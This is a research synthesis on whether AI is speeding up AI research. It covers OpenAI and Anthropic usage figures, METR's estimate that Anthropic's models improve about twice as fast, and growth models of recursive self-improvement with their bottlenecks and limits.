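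An AI model, Fable 5.0, assigned the labels after searching the web. A thorough search can find a precedent for almost anything, so the standard for Invented is very high. Muon, the training algorithm from the NanoGPT speedrun, applies a decades-old method from numerical mathematics to an existing way of updating a network. Under these definitions, Muon might count only as Composed or Modified, despite its importance.

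### How much AI progress has needed invention

How much a lack of inventiveness would hold AI systems back depends on whether the field has advanced mainly through a few large changes or many small ones.

Gundlach and colleagues estimate that better algorithms reduced the computation needed to train a large language model by a factor of 3,360 between 2012 and 2023. The gains from separate improvements multiply, so the table uses logarithms to divide the total among them.

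| Change | Gain | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to the transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and data | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| All the other changes they counted | 2.6-fold | 12% |

The 352-fold figure is an extrapolation from models with at most 29 million parameters. In the experiments, the transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at one level of accuracy and 29 times at a higher one. A small error in how fast this advantage grows would greatly change the estimate for large models. The study also leaves out most improvements in data and everything after 2023, including the training methods behind reasoning models.

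An earlier analysis reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, fitted a statistical model to results from published papers and estimated that the transformer was worth a sevenfold gain, about 20% of the total over nine years. If a single invention had produced most of the progress, one would expect a slowdown after it appeared, but they found no clear slowdown after the transformer. They acknowledge that 20% may be too low if the transformer also made it easier to use more compute productively.

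How much a less inventive system could achieve depends heavily on which estimate is right. On Gundlach and colleagues' figures, efficiency grew about 2.1-fold a year, but would have grown only 1.2-fold without the transformer. On the earlier estimate, it grew about 3.0-fold a year and would have grown 2.4-fold without the transformer. Both calculations assume that nothing else would have taken the transformer's place, which is doubtful because other groups published language networks without recurrence in 2016 and 2017, using a different mechanism.

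A large gain does not always require a new component. The better balance between model size and data came from DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study. Developers had followed earlier advice to spend most of their extra compute on making models larger. DeepMind measured the effects more carefully and found that data should grow as fast as model size. This would probably count as Tuned in TasteVal's scheme, yet Gundlach and colleagues credit it with a larger gain than all the other changes except the transformer.

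Even the transformer consisted largely of published parts. Attention was published in 2014, residual connections (shortcuts that carry information past a layer) in 2015, and layer normalisation, which keeps a network's internal values in a stable range, in 2016. The transformer's designers removed recurrence and ran several attention operations in parallel. Under TasteVal's scheme, it would count as at least Modified, a level that some recent models have reached on much smaller problems.

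## How much AI speeds up research inside AI companies

A model that does well on research tasks may still do little to speed up research at the company that built it, because researchers have to find work it can do, check its output and wait for experiments to run. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both published data on how their staff use AI, and METR examined Anthropic's internal records. The figures for how much faster work or progress has become at Anthropic alone range from 1.1 to 12 times, largely because they measure different things.

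### Inputs, activity and results

Inputs are what a company puts into research, such as researchers' time, hours of agent work, money and compute. Activity is what people and agents do with those inputs, mostly writing code and running experiments. Results are models that can do more than earlier ones or do the same with less compute.

A lab can use more AI and produce more work without improving its models any faster. Suppose it runs ten times as many agents as last year, and they write eight times as much code and run more experiments. If most of the code is for tools that nobody needed before, and the extra experiments test ideas that researchers would once have dismissed, the next model may be no better and arrive no sooner. To show recursive self-improvement, the lab would need evidence that its models are improving faster, and it would have to rule out other causes, such as new staff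 or more chips.

*OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reported that OpenAI's agents produce more than three days of "research output" for each day of human work. OpenAI based this figure on how long the agents ran, counting eight hours as one agent-workday. A researcher who runs four agents for a little over six hours therefore accumulates 3.1 agent-workdays, even if none of the agents finishes anything useful.

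### OpenAI's figures

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, reports 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday across the company's whole research organisation in mid-August. Before June, agents had run for less total time than people had worked. The median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at list prices, and the researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. OpenAI's follow-up of 18 November, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, put the median at $2,400 a day.

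In August, the number of experiments per active experimenter was also the highest since OpenAI began tracking it in January 2025. But OpenAI's supply of compute grew a lot over that period too, so agents may not be the only cause. Researchers have also been asking each other for technical help less often. Posts to one of the main support channels declined, and one team stopped holding office hours for people with broken experiments because so few came. Agents seem to have removed a source of delay by reducing the need for this help.

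Success rates measure results more directly, because they count finished work. According to the November follow-up, OpenAI's agents succeeded without help on an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, over half of the successes in the six months before the September report involved at least one human intervention.

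These rates depend partly on which tasks researchers choose to delegate. Suppose agents succeed at 40% of easier tasks and 10% of harder ones. If researchers delegate equal numbers of each, the success rate is 25%. If they learn to delegate four easier tasks for every harder one, the rate rises to 34% even though the agents haven't improved. The published rates could also understate improvement, because OpenAI found that researchers were delegating longer and higher-level tasks over time.

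OpenAI also sorted the agents' output into phases of research, from deciding what to work on to communicating the findings. In January, most of the output was code for research and infrastructure. By August, every category had grown, especially technical help and monitoring training runs, but high-level planning was still a minimal share. The share of text doesn't reliably show importance, since a decision to cancel a project may take one sentence while the project's code takes thousands of lines. But OpenAI also says that people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue.

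OpenAI's models have not clearly improved faster as agent use has grown. nostalgebraist (2024) examined each company's best scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of comments that the pseudonymous author was still adding to in late 2026. OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in mid-to-late 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and then stayed roughly constant. Agents were too weak in 2024 to explain the change. The surge in agent use came only in 2026, and work from that summer may not have reached a released model yet. OpenAI expects overall progress to grow more slowly than its figures for code and agent use.

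### How uneven the agents' abilities are

The November follow-up also reported that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing model-serving code, the software that runs a finished model for its users. If a project needed one task of each kind, and success at one did not affect the other, the agents would complete both only about 20% of the time.

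A single score for research ability would hide this difference, which matters most when the kind of work the agents do badly is holding up the lab's progress.

The gap partly reflects how hard the tasks are. If people working under the same conditions succeeded at 95% of the monitoring tasks and 40% of the serving tasks, the agents would reach 83% of the human rate on monitoring and 63% on serving, a much smaller difference. OpenAI's engineers do eventually get their serving code to work, so some of the gap probably reflects a real weakness in the agents. Researchers can reduce the effect of this weakness by giving agents the work they do well and doing the rest themselves, but the work left to people still limits how much research speeds up.

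### Anthropic's figures

Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that by May, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into the company's main codebase. The share was in the low single digits before Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

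Anthropic warns that the eightfold figure is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. Some of the code also does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, which the engineer in charge estimated would have taken a person four years. But Anthropic would probably not have paid an engineer to spend four years on those errors, so the fixes were worth less than four years of an engineer's normal work.

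Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to work out what an eightfold increase in code implies for research as a whole (Kwa 2026). If each line is as good and concise as before 2025, standard economic models all imply that coding agents alone more than doubled researchers' effective output. Others at METR disagree. The assumption about quality is also doubtful for part of the period, because many Anthropic employees thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about equal by mid-2026.

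In one of its more direct tests of research skill, Anthropic asks each new Claude model to speed up the code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. The speed-up depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, so Anthropic recommends comparing the models with one another and with people instead of relying on the 52-fold figure.

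In another project, agents studied whether a weak AI model can supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap closed between the weak supervisor's own performance (the worst expected outcome) and that of a strong model trained on correct answers (the best). Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined agent time and about $18,000 of compute. The research was impressive, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring rule, the method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models, and the work did not directly produce a better Claude.

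Anthropic also tested whether Claude could choose the next step in an investigation. Its researchers found 129 moments in real work sessions when a person had taken an unhelpful detour. They showed Claude only what had happened up to that point and had it suggest a next step. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, then compared that suggestion with the person's choice. It rated the suggestion better in 51% of comparisons for Opus 4.5 and 64% for Mythos Preview.

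The test favours Claude because it uses only moments when the person had chosen poorly. On 127 other moments, when the person had chosen well, the models won only about 20% of the time. If half of a researcher's choices were poor and half were good, a model with win rates of 64% and 20% would beat the person 42% of the time. The rise from Opus 4.5 to Mythos Preview is better evidence, because both models were tested on the same moments.

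### Why self-reports mislead

In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 members of its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that by October, employees who voted in informal Slack polls said on average that the strongest internal model made them about 12 times as fast.

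People can be wrong even about whether AI helps them. Between February and June 2025, METR ran a randomised trial in which experienced open-source developers did some tasks with AI tools and others without. The tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), but the developers believed it had made them faster (METR, 2026). One possible reason is that people notice the typing they avoid more than the time they spend writing instructions, waiting and correcting mistakes.

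The trial used the tools of early 2025, so its 19% slowdown is not evidence about the agents of late 2026. METR began a second experiment in August 2025 but could not get a reliable answer. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains that many more developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. If AI made half of all developers three times as fast and the other half 1.2 times as fast, and only the second half agreed to join, the experiment would measure a speed-up of just 1.2 times.

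METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably changed who took part. Developers who ran several agents at once could not reliably say how long each task took. The raw results showed some evidence of a speed-up. Becker and colleagues think AI probably helped developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but they consider their data very weak evidence of how much more.

Estimates also depend on whether people are asked about the speed or the value of their work. In METR's (2026) survey, published in May, the median respondent reported working 3 times as fast, but the median increase in value was only 1.4- to 2-fold, depending on how METR asked. Someone who uses AI to finish five minor jobs in a morning works much faster without adding much value. Respondents also estimated that AI had already raised the value of their work 1.3-fold in March 2025, when METR's trial was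 measuring a slowdown in a different group.

METR (2026) applied similar criticisms to a staff survey in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. METR judged that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk because of its sample size, its coarse questions, the way Anthropic framed them, and the known difficulty of getting accurate answers. Anthropic accepts part of this criticism and expects the true gain in its March poll was somewhat below fourfold.

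### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR looked at results instead in its assessment of 5 November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic for the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal records of benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR did not request or receive access to Anthropic's unreleased models.

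The main measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast Anthropic's scores rose from March 2024 to October 2025 with how fast they have risen since. Brinsa notes that the records included the date when each model became available to most employees, which let METR put all the models on one timeline, including unreleased ones that outsiders would not otherwise see.

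| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, compared with the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Main AECI analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. It doesn't account for uncertainty about which models to include or how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed. Changing the assumed distribution alone can move the estimate anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well. The estimate depends on this assumption because the AECI, like the ECI, has no natural unit.

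METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's own index may have scored its earlier models too low, which would make the later rise look too steep. Or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than other companies do, in which case an index that includes other companies' models would understate Anthropic's recent progress.

METR's overall judgement also draws on evidence the public cannot see. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it did this because the information could help other developers go faster. Publishing it might not have settled the matter, because much of it had several plausible interpretations and researchers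 at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. Members of the METR team did not all agree, even with full access to what Anthropic had shared.

METR is also not fully independent. It is funded by donations and took no payment (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*), but it depends on AI companies for access and free use of their models. One team member declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Midway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between capabilities and safety.

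The assessment corrected Anthropic's public report from August, which had described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. The private version gave a central estimate just below twofold and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

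Anthropic's various figures differ far less in accuracy than in what they count:

| Figure for Anthropic | Increase | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Code merged per engineer per day, spring 2026 against 2024 | 8 times | Activity |
| Staff estimates of their own output, March 2026 | 4 times | Self-reported activity |
| Staff estimates of their own speed, October 2026 | 12 times | Self-reported activity |
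| Growth of the AECI since October 2025 | 1.9 times | Results |

A company's researchers could work much faster and still improve its models only twice as fast, because progress also depends on compute. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates that researchers would have to work perhaps ten times as fast to double the pace of progress, and notes that this is close to the 12 in the Slack polls. The estimate is very uncertain and the polls were emoji votes, so their agreement is only weak evidence for either figure.

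### Rival explanations for the acceleration

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but stresses how uncertain this is. If the pace has doubled, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times what it was before. If the pace has risen to only 1.4 times what it was and AI accounts for half of the increase, AI alone would have raised it to 1.2 times.

The simplest alternative explanation for the acceleration is that Anthropic used more training compute. Todd considered a one-off increase in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, written after Mythos appeared, because Mythos cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor and so might be about five times as large. He also thought the result might be a fluke, or that Anthropic might be catching up with its rivals. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports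 that METR has since seen the company's compute records and is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration.

Later models also make a fluke or a single jump less likely. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that newer internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9, and that the unreleased models rule out a jump at Mythos followed by progress at the old pace. With public models alone, one could still argue for that pattern.

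A one-time jump could still explain part of the rise. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier pace, also fits quite well. Recent progress on the chart is about 29 points a year, which implies an earlier pace of about 15 if progress sped up 1.9 times. A year at 1.9 times that earlier pace adds 28.5 points, and a 4-point jump plus a year at 1.63 times the earlier pace adds almost the same. The two cases lead to different forecasts because the jump does not repeat.

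Changes other than AI may have contributed more to Anthropic's speed-up at first. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor, and staff did not agree on how much was due to AI. METR thinks that factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, and that AI had become the main cause by October 2026. The comparison may also overstate the recent speed-up, because Anthropic's progress before late 2025 was relatively slow.

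nostalgebraist proposes a more specific cause. OpenAI's pace doubled when it began training reasoning models with large-scale reinforcement learning. Anthropic's pace roughly doubled about a year later, and each company shows only one such change. If the same method simply reached Anthropic later, coding agents need not have caused either change. This fits METR's view that AI was not the main cause at the start. The disagreement is about why the faster pace has lasted, and OpenAI's trend since 2024 suggests that a better training method can keep progress at a higher rate for a long time without help from agents. METR's reasons for crediting AI with the later period are among the redacted material.

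Compute for experiments is a further possibility, separate from the compute in the main training runs. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which the rate of software progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If AI doubles the effective amount of research labour and the company also doubles its research compute, progress becomes twice as fast. The extra labour alone would make it 1.46 times as fast, and the extra compute alone 1.37 times. Tadepalli concludes that AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration is below 50%. This conclusion depends on Anthropic having increased its research compute in proportion to AI's help, which it had good reason to do. But if Anthropic bought the extra compute because AI had given it more experiments to run, AI also indirectly caused the gain from that compute.

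More data could help separate these explanations. If a new training method caused the acceleration, Anthropic's pace should stay near its new level. If AI's help caused it and that help keeps growing, the pace should rise again as the models improve, and OpenAI should also show a second acceleration now that its researchers rely heavily on agents.

### Is greater intelligence the cause?

Even if METR is right about the 80%, "AI" covers several changes: the models became more capable, but companies also ran more copies of them, gave them better tools and taught staff how to use them. A lab that ran ten times as many copies of last year's model might speed up its research without using a more intelligent system. OpenAI's figures for agent-workdays and spending can't separate these effects, because both rise when the company runs more copies of the same model.

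Success on tasks of a fixed difficulty is better evidence of improving quality. Running more agents can't by itself explain the rise from 23% to 46% on OpenAI's two-to-four-hour tasks, unless researchers ran several agents on each task and kept the best attempt. Anthropic's tests of code optimisation and next steps also used similar problems for each model, and newer models did better in all three cases. But the newer models had probably also had more training on programming and research. Although the results support the claim that more capable models make better researchers, they don't show that general intelligence is the reason.

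Comparing companies doesn't help much yet. OpenAI's and Anthropic's best models have similar ECI scores, so if general intelligence determined how fast research went, one might expect research at both companies to have sped up at about the same time. According to nostalgebraist's reading, it did not. But the companies also differ in compute, staff and training methods, and two companies are too few to separate the effects of these factors.

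A company could learn more about how much AI speeds up its research by randomly giving some teams an older model for several months, then comparing their contributions to the company's next model with those of other teams. METR's pilot with Fable 5 and Opus 4.6 ran this kind of comparison on a single task over eight hours. A longer trial would slow the company's research while it is racing competitors, and METR has already found that many developers refuse to work without AI.

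All these figures also describe people and AI working together, with people choosing the direction. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027. But according to METR, in October 2026 AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although researchers reported "signs of life" that it might soon.

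## When better designers would produce self-sustaining improvement

METR found that Anthropic's models now improve about twice as fast as before, but this is a single gain in speed. The pace will keep rising only if each improvement makes the next one arrive sooner. Better AI designers help, but improvements get harder to find as a field matures, so progress could keep slowing even as the designers get better.

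*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calls an acceleration self-sustaining if AI systems can keep it going without growth in outside inputs such as staff and training compute. The paper points out that even full automation of AI research would not guarantee this, although Good thought an explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) gives a toy example in which progress slows even though the AI workforce keeps doubling. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers contain enough ideas to double the software's efficiency. After two months, the same chips can run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months to write them. If the one after that takes 18 papers, four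 researchers need four and a half months.

Now suppose the second doubling takes only three papers and the third takes four and a half. The researchers then need 1.5 months for the second doubling and about 1.1 months for the third. Each doubling takes three quarters as long as the last, so any number of doublings fits into eight months. Progress speeds up if each doubling needs less than twice as many papers as the one before, and slows down if it needs more.

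### The growth model

The economist Charles Jones introduced a general equation for this kind of process in 1995. Ord writes it as

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

- A is the level of technology, which here means how efficiently AI software turns computation into research work.
- t is time, and dA/dt is the rate at which A rises.
- L is the amount of research labour.
- δ is the productivity of that labour.
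- λ is how well extra researchers add up. It is 1 if twice the labour brings twice the progress, and lower if researchers duplicate one another's work.
- β is how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, the same labour always brings the same percentage gain. If β is above 0, the percentage gain shrinks as A rises.

With a fixed number of human researchers and a β above 0, A grows more slowly than exponentially. AI changes this because better software also supplies more labour. If C is the compute available for running AI researchers, they supply L = C·A. Substituting this into the equation gives

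dA/dt = δ (C·A)^λ A^(1−β) = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

If C stays fixed, δC^λ is a constant, k, so

dA/dt = k A^r, where r = 1 + λ − β

The exponent r is above 1 if λ is larger than β, that is, if the extra labour from each improvement outweighs the extra difficulty of the next. If λ is 0.8, for instance, a β of 1 gives r = 0.8, a β of 0.8 gives r = 1, and a β of 0.6 gives r = 1.2. When A starts at 1 and k is 1, A = (1 + (1 − r)t)^(1/(1−r)), or e^t if r is 1.

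| Time | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 5.4 | 7.4 | 12.9 |
| 3 | 10.5 | 20.1 | 97.7 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 54.6 | 3,125 |
| 5 | 32 | 148 | infinite |

With r = 1.2, each doubling of A takes 13% less time than the one before, so A passes every finite level before time 5. Mathematicians call this a singularity. With r = 0.8, A never stops growing, but each doubling takes 15% more time than the one before.

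At time 1, the highest of the three values is about 23% above the lowest. Measures of AI progress are too noisy to distinguish curves this close, so researchers could not tell from early data which path AI development was on.

### Efficiency, intelligence and the time each generation takes

Ord points out that A in this model measures efficiency, not intelligence. If A rises tenfold, the same chips can run ten times as many AI researchers, but none of them is cleverer. He suggests treating the result as a lower bound on what could happen, because AI systems could also work on making their successors more intelligent.

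But extra copies may be a poor substitute for intelligence. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) notes that in the standard model, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. If no number of students could, a company can't replace a more intelligent system with many copies of a less intelligent one, and the model overstates what efficiency alone can achieve.

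Ord also shows that growth can be faster than exponential without reaching a singularity. This happens if dA/dt = A log A, which could describe a research community in which each member becomes slightly more productive as the community grows. If A starts at 2, it passes a million by time 3 but remains finite at every later time. The usual equation cannot represent this case because it allows only powers of A.

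Ord's most important correction is that developers build AI systems one after another, whereas the equation treats improvement as continuous. He calls the time taken by each cycle of the feedback loop the generation time. If it never falls below some minimum, only a finite number of generations fit into any finite period, so A can't become infinite in that period however much each generation gains. A singularity requires generation times that shrink towards zero fast enough for infinitely many generations to fit into a finite time. A would then become infinite even if each generation added only a small fixed amount.

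Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, described such a process in 1985. Suppose AIs that do research double the speed of computers in two years. Running on the faster computers, they then work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that six months. Infinitely many doublings fit into four years. But if no doubling can take less than three months, only five fit into four years, for a 32-fold gain. After that, growth is only exponential, at 16-fold a year.

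Developers could shorten generations to some extent. In an example from Forethought, training becomes 30 times as efficient. A company could use this to make training runs a third as long and still have a tenfold gain left for building a larger model. Ord expects there to be a limit to such reductions. Some loops, such as an agent rewriting its own scaffold, already take only seconds, but he thinks their gains would soon run out.

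He considers it plausible that an explosion would go through several phases. Progress would start out exponential at the pace of human research, then accelerate as automation shortened each generation. Once generations couldn't get any shorter, growth would become exponential again at a much higher rate, and finally level off near some limit. He thinks even a constant tenfold speed-up would be dangerous, because it would pack a decade of progress into each year.

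### Estimates of the returns to research

A has no natural unit, so researchers can't measure λ and β separately, but they can estimate the ratio λ/β. Dividing the growth equation by A gives the growth rate, δ L^λ A^(−β). If that rate has stayed roughly steady while research labour grew, A^β must have grown about as fast as L^λ, so A doubled about λ/β times for each doubling of labour.

Several papers call this ratio r as well, but it is a different number from the exponent above. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, the exponent is 1.1 and the ratio is 1.2. The two are always on the same side of 1, so either can show whether progress would accelerate.

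Tadepalli collected published estimates of the ratio by Davidson and Houlden, by Erdil and colleagues, and by Ho and Whitfill, and added a new one.

| Estimate | Field | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
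| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |

Most of the central values are above 1, but only one of the ranges lies entirely above it.

Eth and Davidson started from an Epoch AI analysis of image recognition, which estimated the ratio at 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4, and measured research effort by the number of researchers in the field. They raised the estimate to about 1 to 4 because efficiency figures leave out new capabilities and improvements made after training. They then lowered it to between 0.5 and 2 for a world where the amount of hardware stops growing, since past researchers had more and more compute for their experiments. Both adjustments are judgements, and either could move the ratio across 1.

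Tadepalli's estimate is just as sensitive to its inputs. It divides the logarithmic growth rate of efficiency, 0.92 (about 2.5-fold a year), by that of research staff, 0.86 (about 2.4-fold a year), which gives a ratio of 1.07. The efficiency figure combines four sources. Using only the most relevant one, which tracks how much less computation models need to reach a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science, would raise the ratio to 1.36. But research also uses compute, which has grown faster than staff. If total research input tripled each year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, the original ratio would fall to 0.84.

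A ratio below 1 would still allow a period of fast progress. Forethought supposes that software doubles in one month when AI first takes over all AI research. With a ratio of 0.7, the next doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software improves roughly 30-fold in a little under a year. With a ratio of 3, they take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

### How much research a gain in capability must add

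Cunningham and colleagues also calculate how much a gain in general capability must increase research effort for progress to sustain itself. They assume a returns ratio of 1, which means a doubling of algorithmic efficiency must double total research effort. In past models, a doubling of effective compute went with a rise of about 4.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), so each ECI point must raise research effort by about 15%.

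They estimate that the actual figure has been around 9% since coding agents arrived. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out when it was still unclear whether AI helped engineers. Anthropic staff later reported being about four times as productive with Claude, and a 9% gain for each of the 16 points compounds to roughly the same multiple.

Even 9% is probably too high as an average, because staff tend to overestimate their gains and human work is only one input to research. If labour has a weight of 0.55, as in Tadepalli's model of Anthropic's research, a fourfold gain in staff productivity raises total research effort only 2.1-fold, or about 5% per ECI point. But Cunningham and colleagues think the effect per point probably grew over the period. The compute multiplier on TasteVal has risen by about 16% per ECI point since December 2025, though TasteVal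 measures only how well a model chooses and interprets experiments.

### Ideas that get harder to find

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the easy fish go first. The pharmaceutical industry produced more than 40 approved drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, but less than one in the 2000s. Semiconductor research became 18 times less productive between 1971 and 2014. Moore's law, the doubling of computing hardware's capacity every two years, held only because the industry spent far more on research. He adds that the difficulty comes from the problems themselves, so replacing human researchers with AI would not remove it.

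The growth model already includes this objection as β. Acceleration depends on whether research ability rises faster than difficulty, and the semiconductor example suggests that it does. Capacity doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, while the research needed to sustain the trend rose about 18-fold, or 4.2 doublings. This is about five doublings of capacity for each doubling of research. Forethought cites similar ratios of about 7 for computing hardware in general and 5 for graphics chips, though these may be somewhat too high.

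Diminishing productivity is a stronger objection to a long intelligence explosion than to a short one. Thorstad accepts that it may not seriously threaten research that goes only slightly beyond current knowledge, but he doubts that rapid growth could continue until machines are as far beyond people as people are beyond mice. The returns ratio could fall as researchers use up the best ideas, and if it starts at 1.2, a modest fall is enough to turn acceleration into a slowdown. Genewein and colleagues suggest that more capable AI could offset some of this difficulty by forming better hypotheses and needing fewer experiments.

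### Physical limits

Thorstad also argues that physical limits end every period of rapid growth. The transistors in the best chips are about ten times as wide as a typical atom, chips overheat if too much power runs through them, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. He uses human population to warn against extrapolating from past growth. A 1960 model fitted past population growth with an accelerating curve that reached infinity in 2026, but in 2019 the United Nations projected that the population would level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

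Limits of this kind eventually end growth, but growth can accelerate before then. The 1960 model was wrong about 2026, but population growth had been accelerating. Forethought sees no good reason for the limit for AI to be just above human ability, since people are simply the first animals on Earth intelligent enough to do science. The first AI systems able to automate AI research will probably need far more computation to train than a human brain uses while growing up, which suggests there is room to make training more efficient.

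But nobody knows how far away the limits are, and an explosion might stop before reaching the limits of physics. Ord lists several nearer limits, including the best performance possible with silicon chips, with neural networks, or with the available training data.

### The chess example

Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, questioned how much greater intelligence would help a designer. In a January 2018 post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, he examined the Elo ratings of chess programs. Elo is the standard measure of chess skill, and a player rated 100 points above an opponent can expect to win 64% of the time. Computing power and the performance of chess algorithms had both grown exponentially for more than 30 years, but ratings had risen in almost a straight line.

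Felten asked what would happen if exponential gains in a machine's intelligence brought only linear gains in its skill at designing machines. Intelligence I would then grow at a rate proportional to log I. After a time T, it would reach roughly T log T, which is only slightly faster than linear growth. He found it very plausible that machine design has diminishing returns of this kind.

The best reply is that Elo is a logarithmic scale, as Ord explains. A lead of 100 points means odds of about 1.8 to 1, 200 points about 3.2 to 1, and 1,000 points about 316 to 1. A program that gains the same number of points every year multiplies its odds against a fixed opponent by the same factor every year, so one could equally say that chess programs have improved exponentially.

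Whether the growth Felten describes counts as slow also depends on the scale used to measure intelligence. If intelligence grows as T log T on a scale like Elo, the corresponding odds grow as T^T, which is faster than any exponential. He is right that this kind of growth never reaches a singularity, and that holds on both scales.

Thorstad makes a broader version of the argument, citing a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modelling that found exponential growth in computing power and linear gains in performance in all five. Ord's reply works for Go, which also uses Elo ratings, but less well for weather forecasts, whose accuracy has more natural units. Thorstad adds that the number of transistors on the best chips grew by a factor of 33 million in 50 years, and few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. Anyone who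 expects an intelligence explosion has to say which measure of intelligence is growing and why that growth should make AI better at designing AI systems.

### Bottlenecks

Suppose a research project takes 100 hours, and AI makes 80 of them ten times faster. Those 80 hours shrink to 8, but the other 20 remain, so the project takes 28 hours and the whole is only about 3.6 times faster. In general, if AI makes a share p of the work s times faster, the overall speed-up is

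1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

| Share of the work AI speeds up | 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

Thorstad concludes that a single process that is hard to improve may be enough to hold up recursive self-improvement. That process could be mining materials, building factories or supplying electricity.

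In software research, the share of work that only people can do may shrink as AI improves. Tadepalli estimates that each doubling of AI's time horizon automates about 60% of this remaining work. If people still do 20% of the work, one doubling reduces their share to 8% and a second to about 3%, which raises the maximum speed-up from 5 times to 12.5 and then to about 31. This assumes that a task's difficulty for AI depends only on its length. Choosing a research direction may remain hard for AI even if it takes a person little time.

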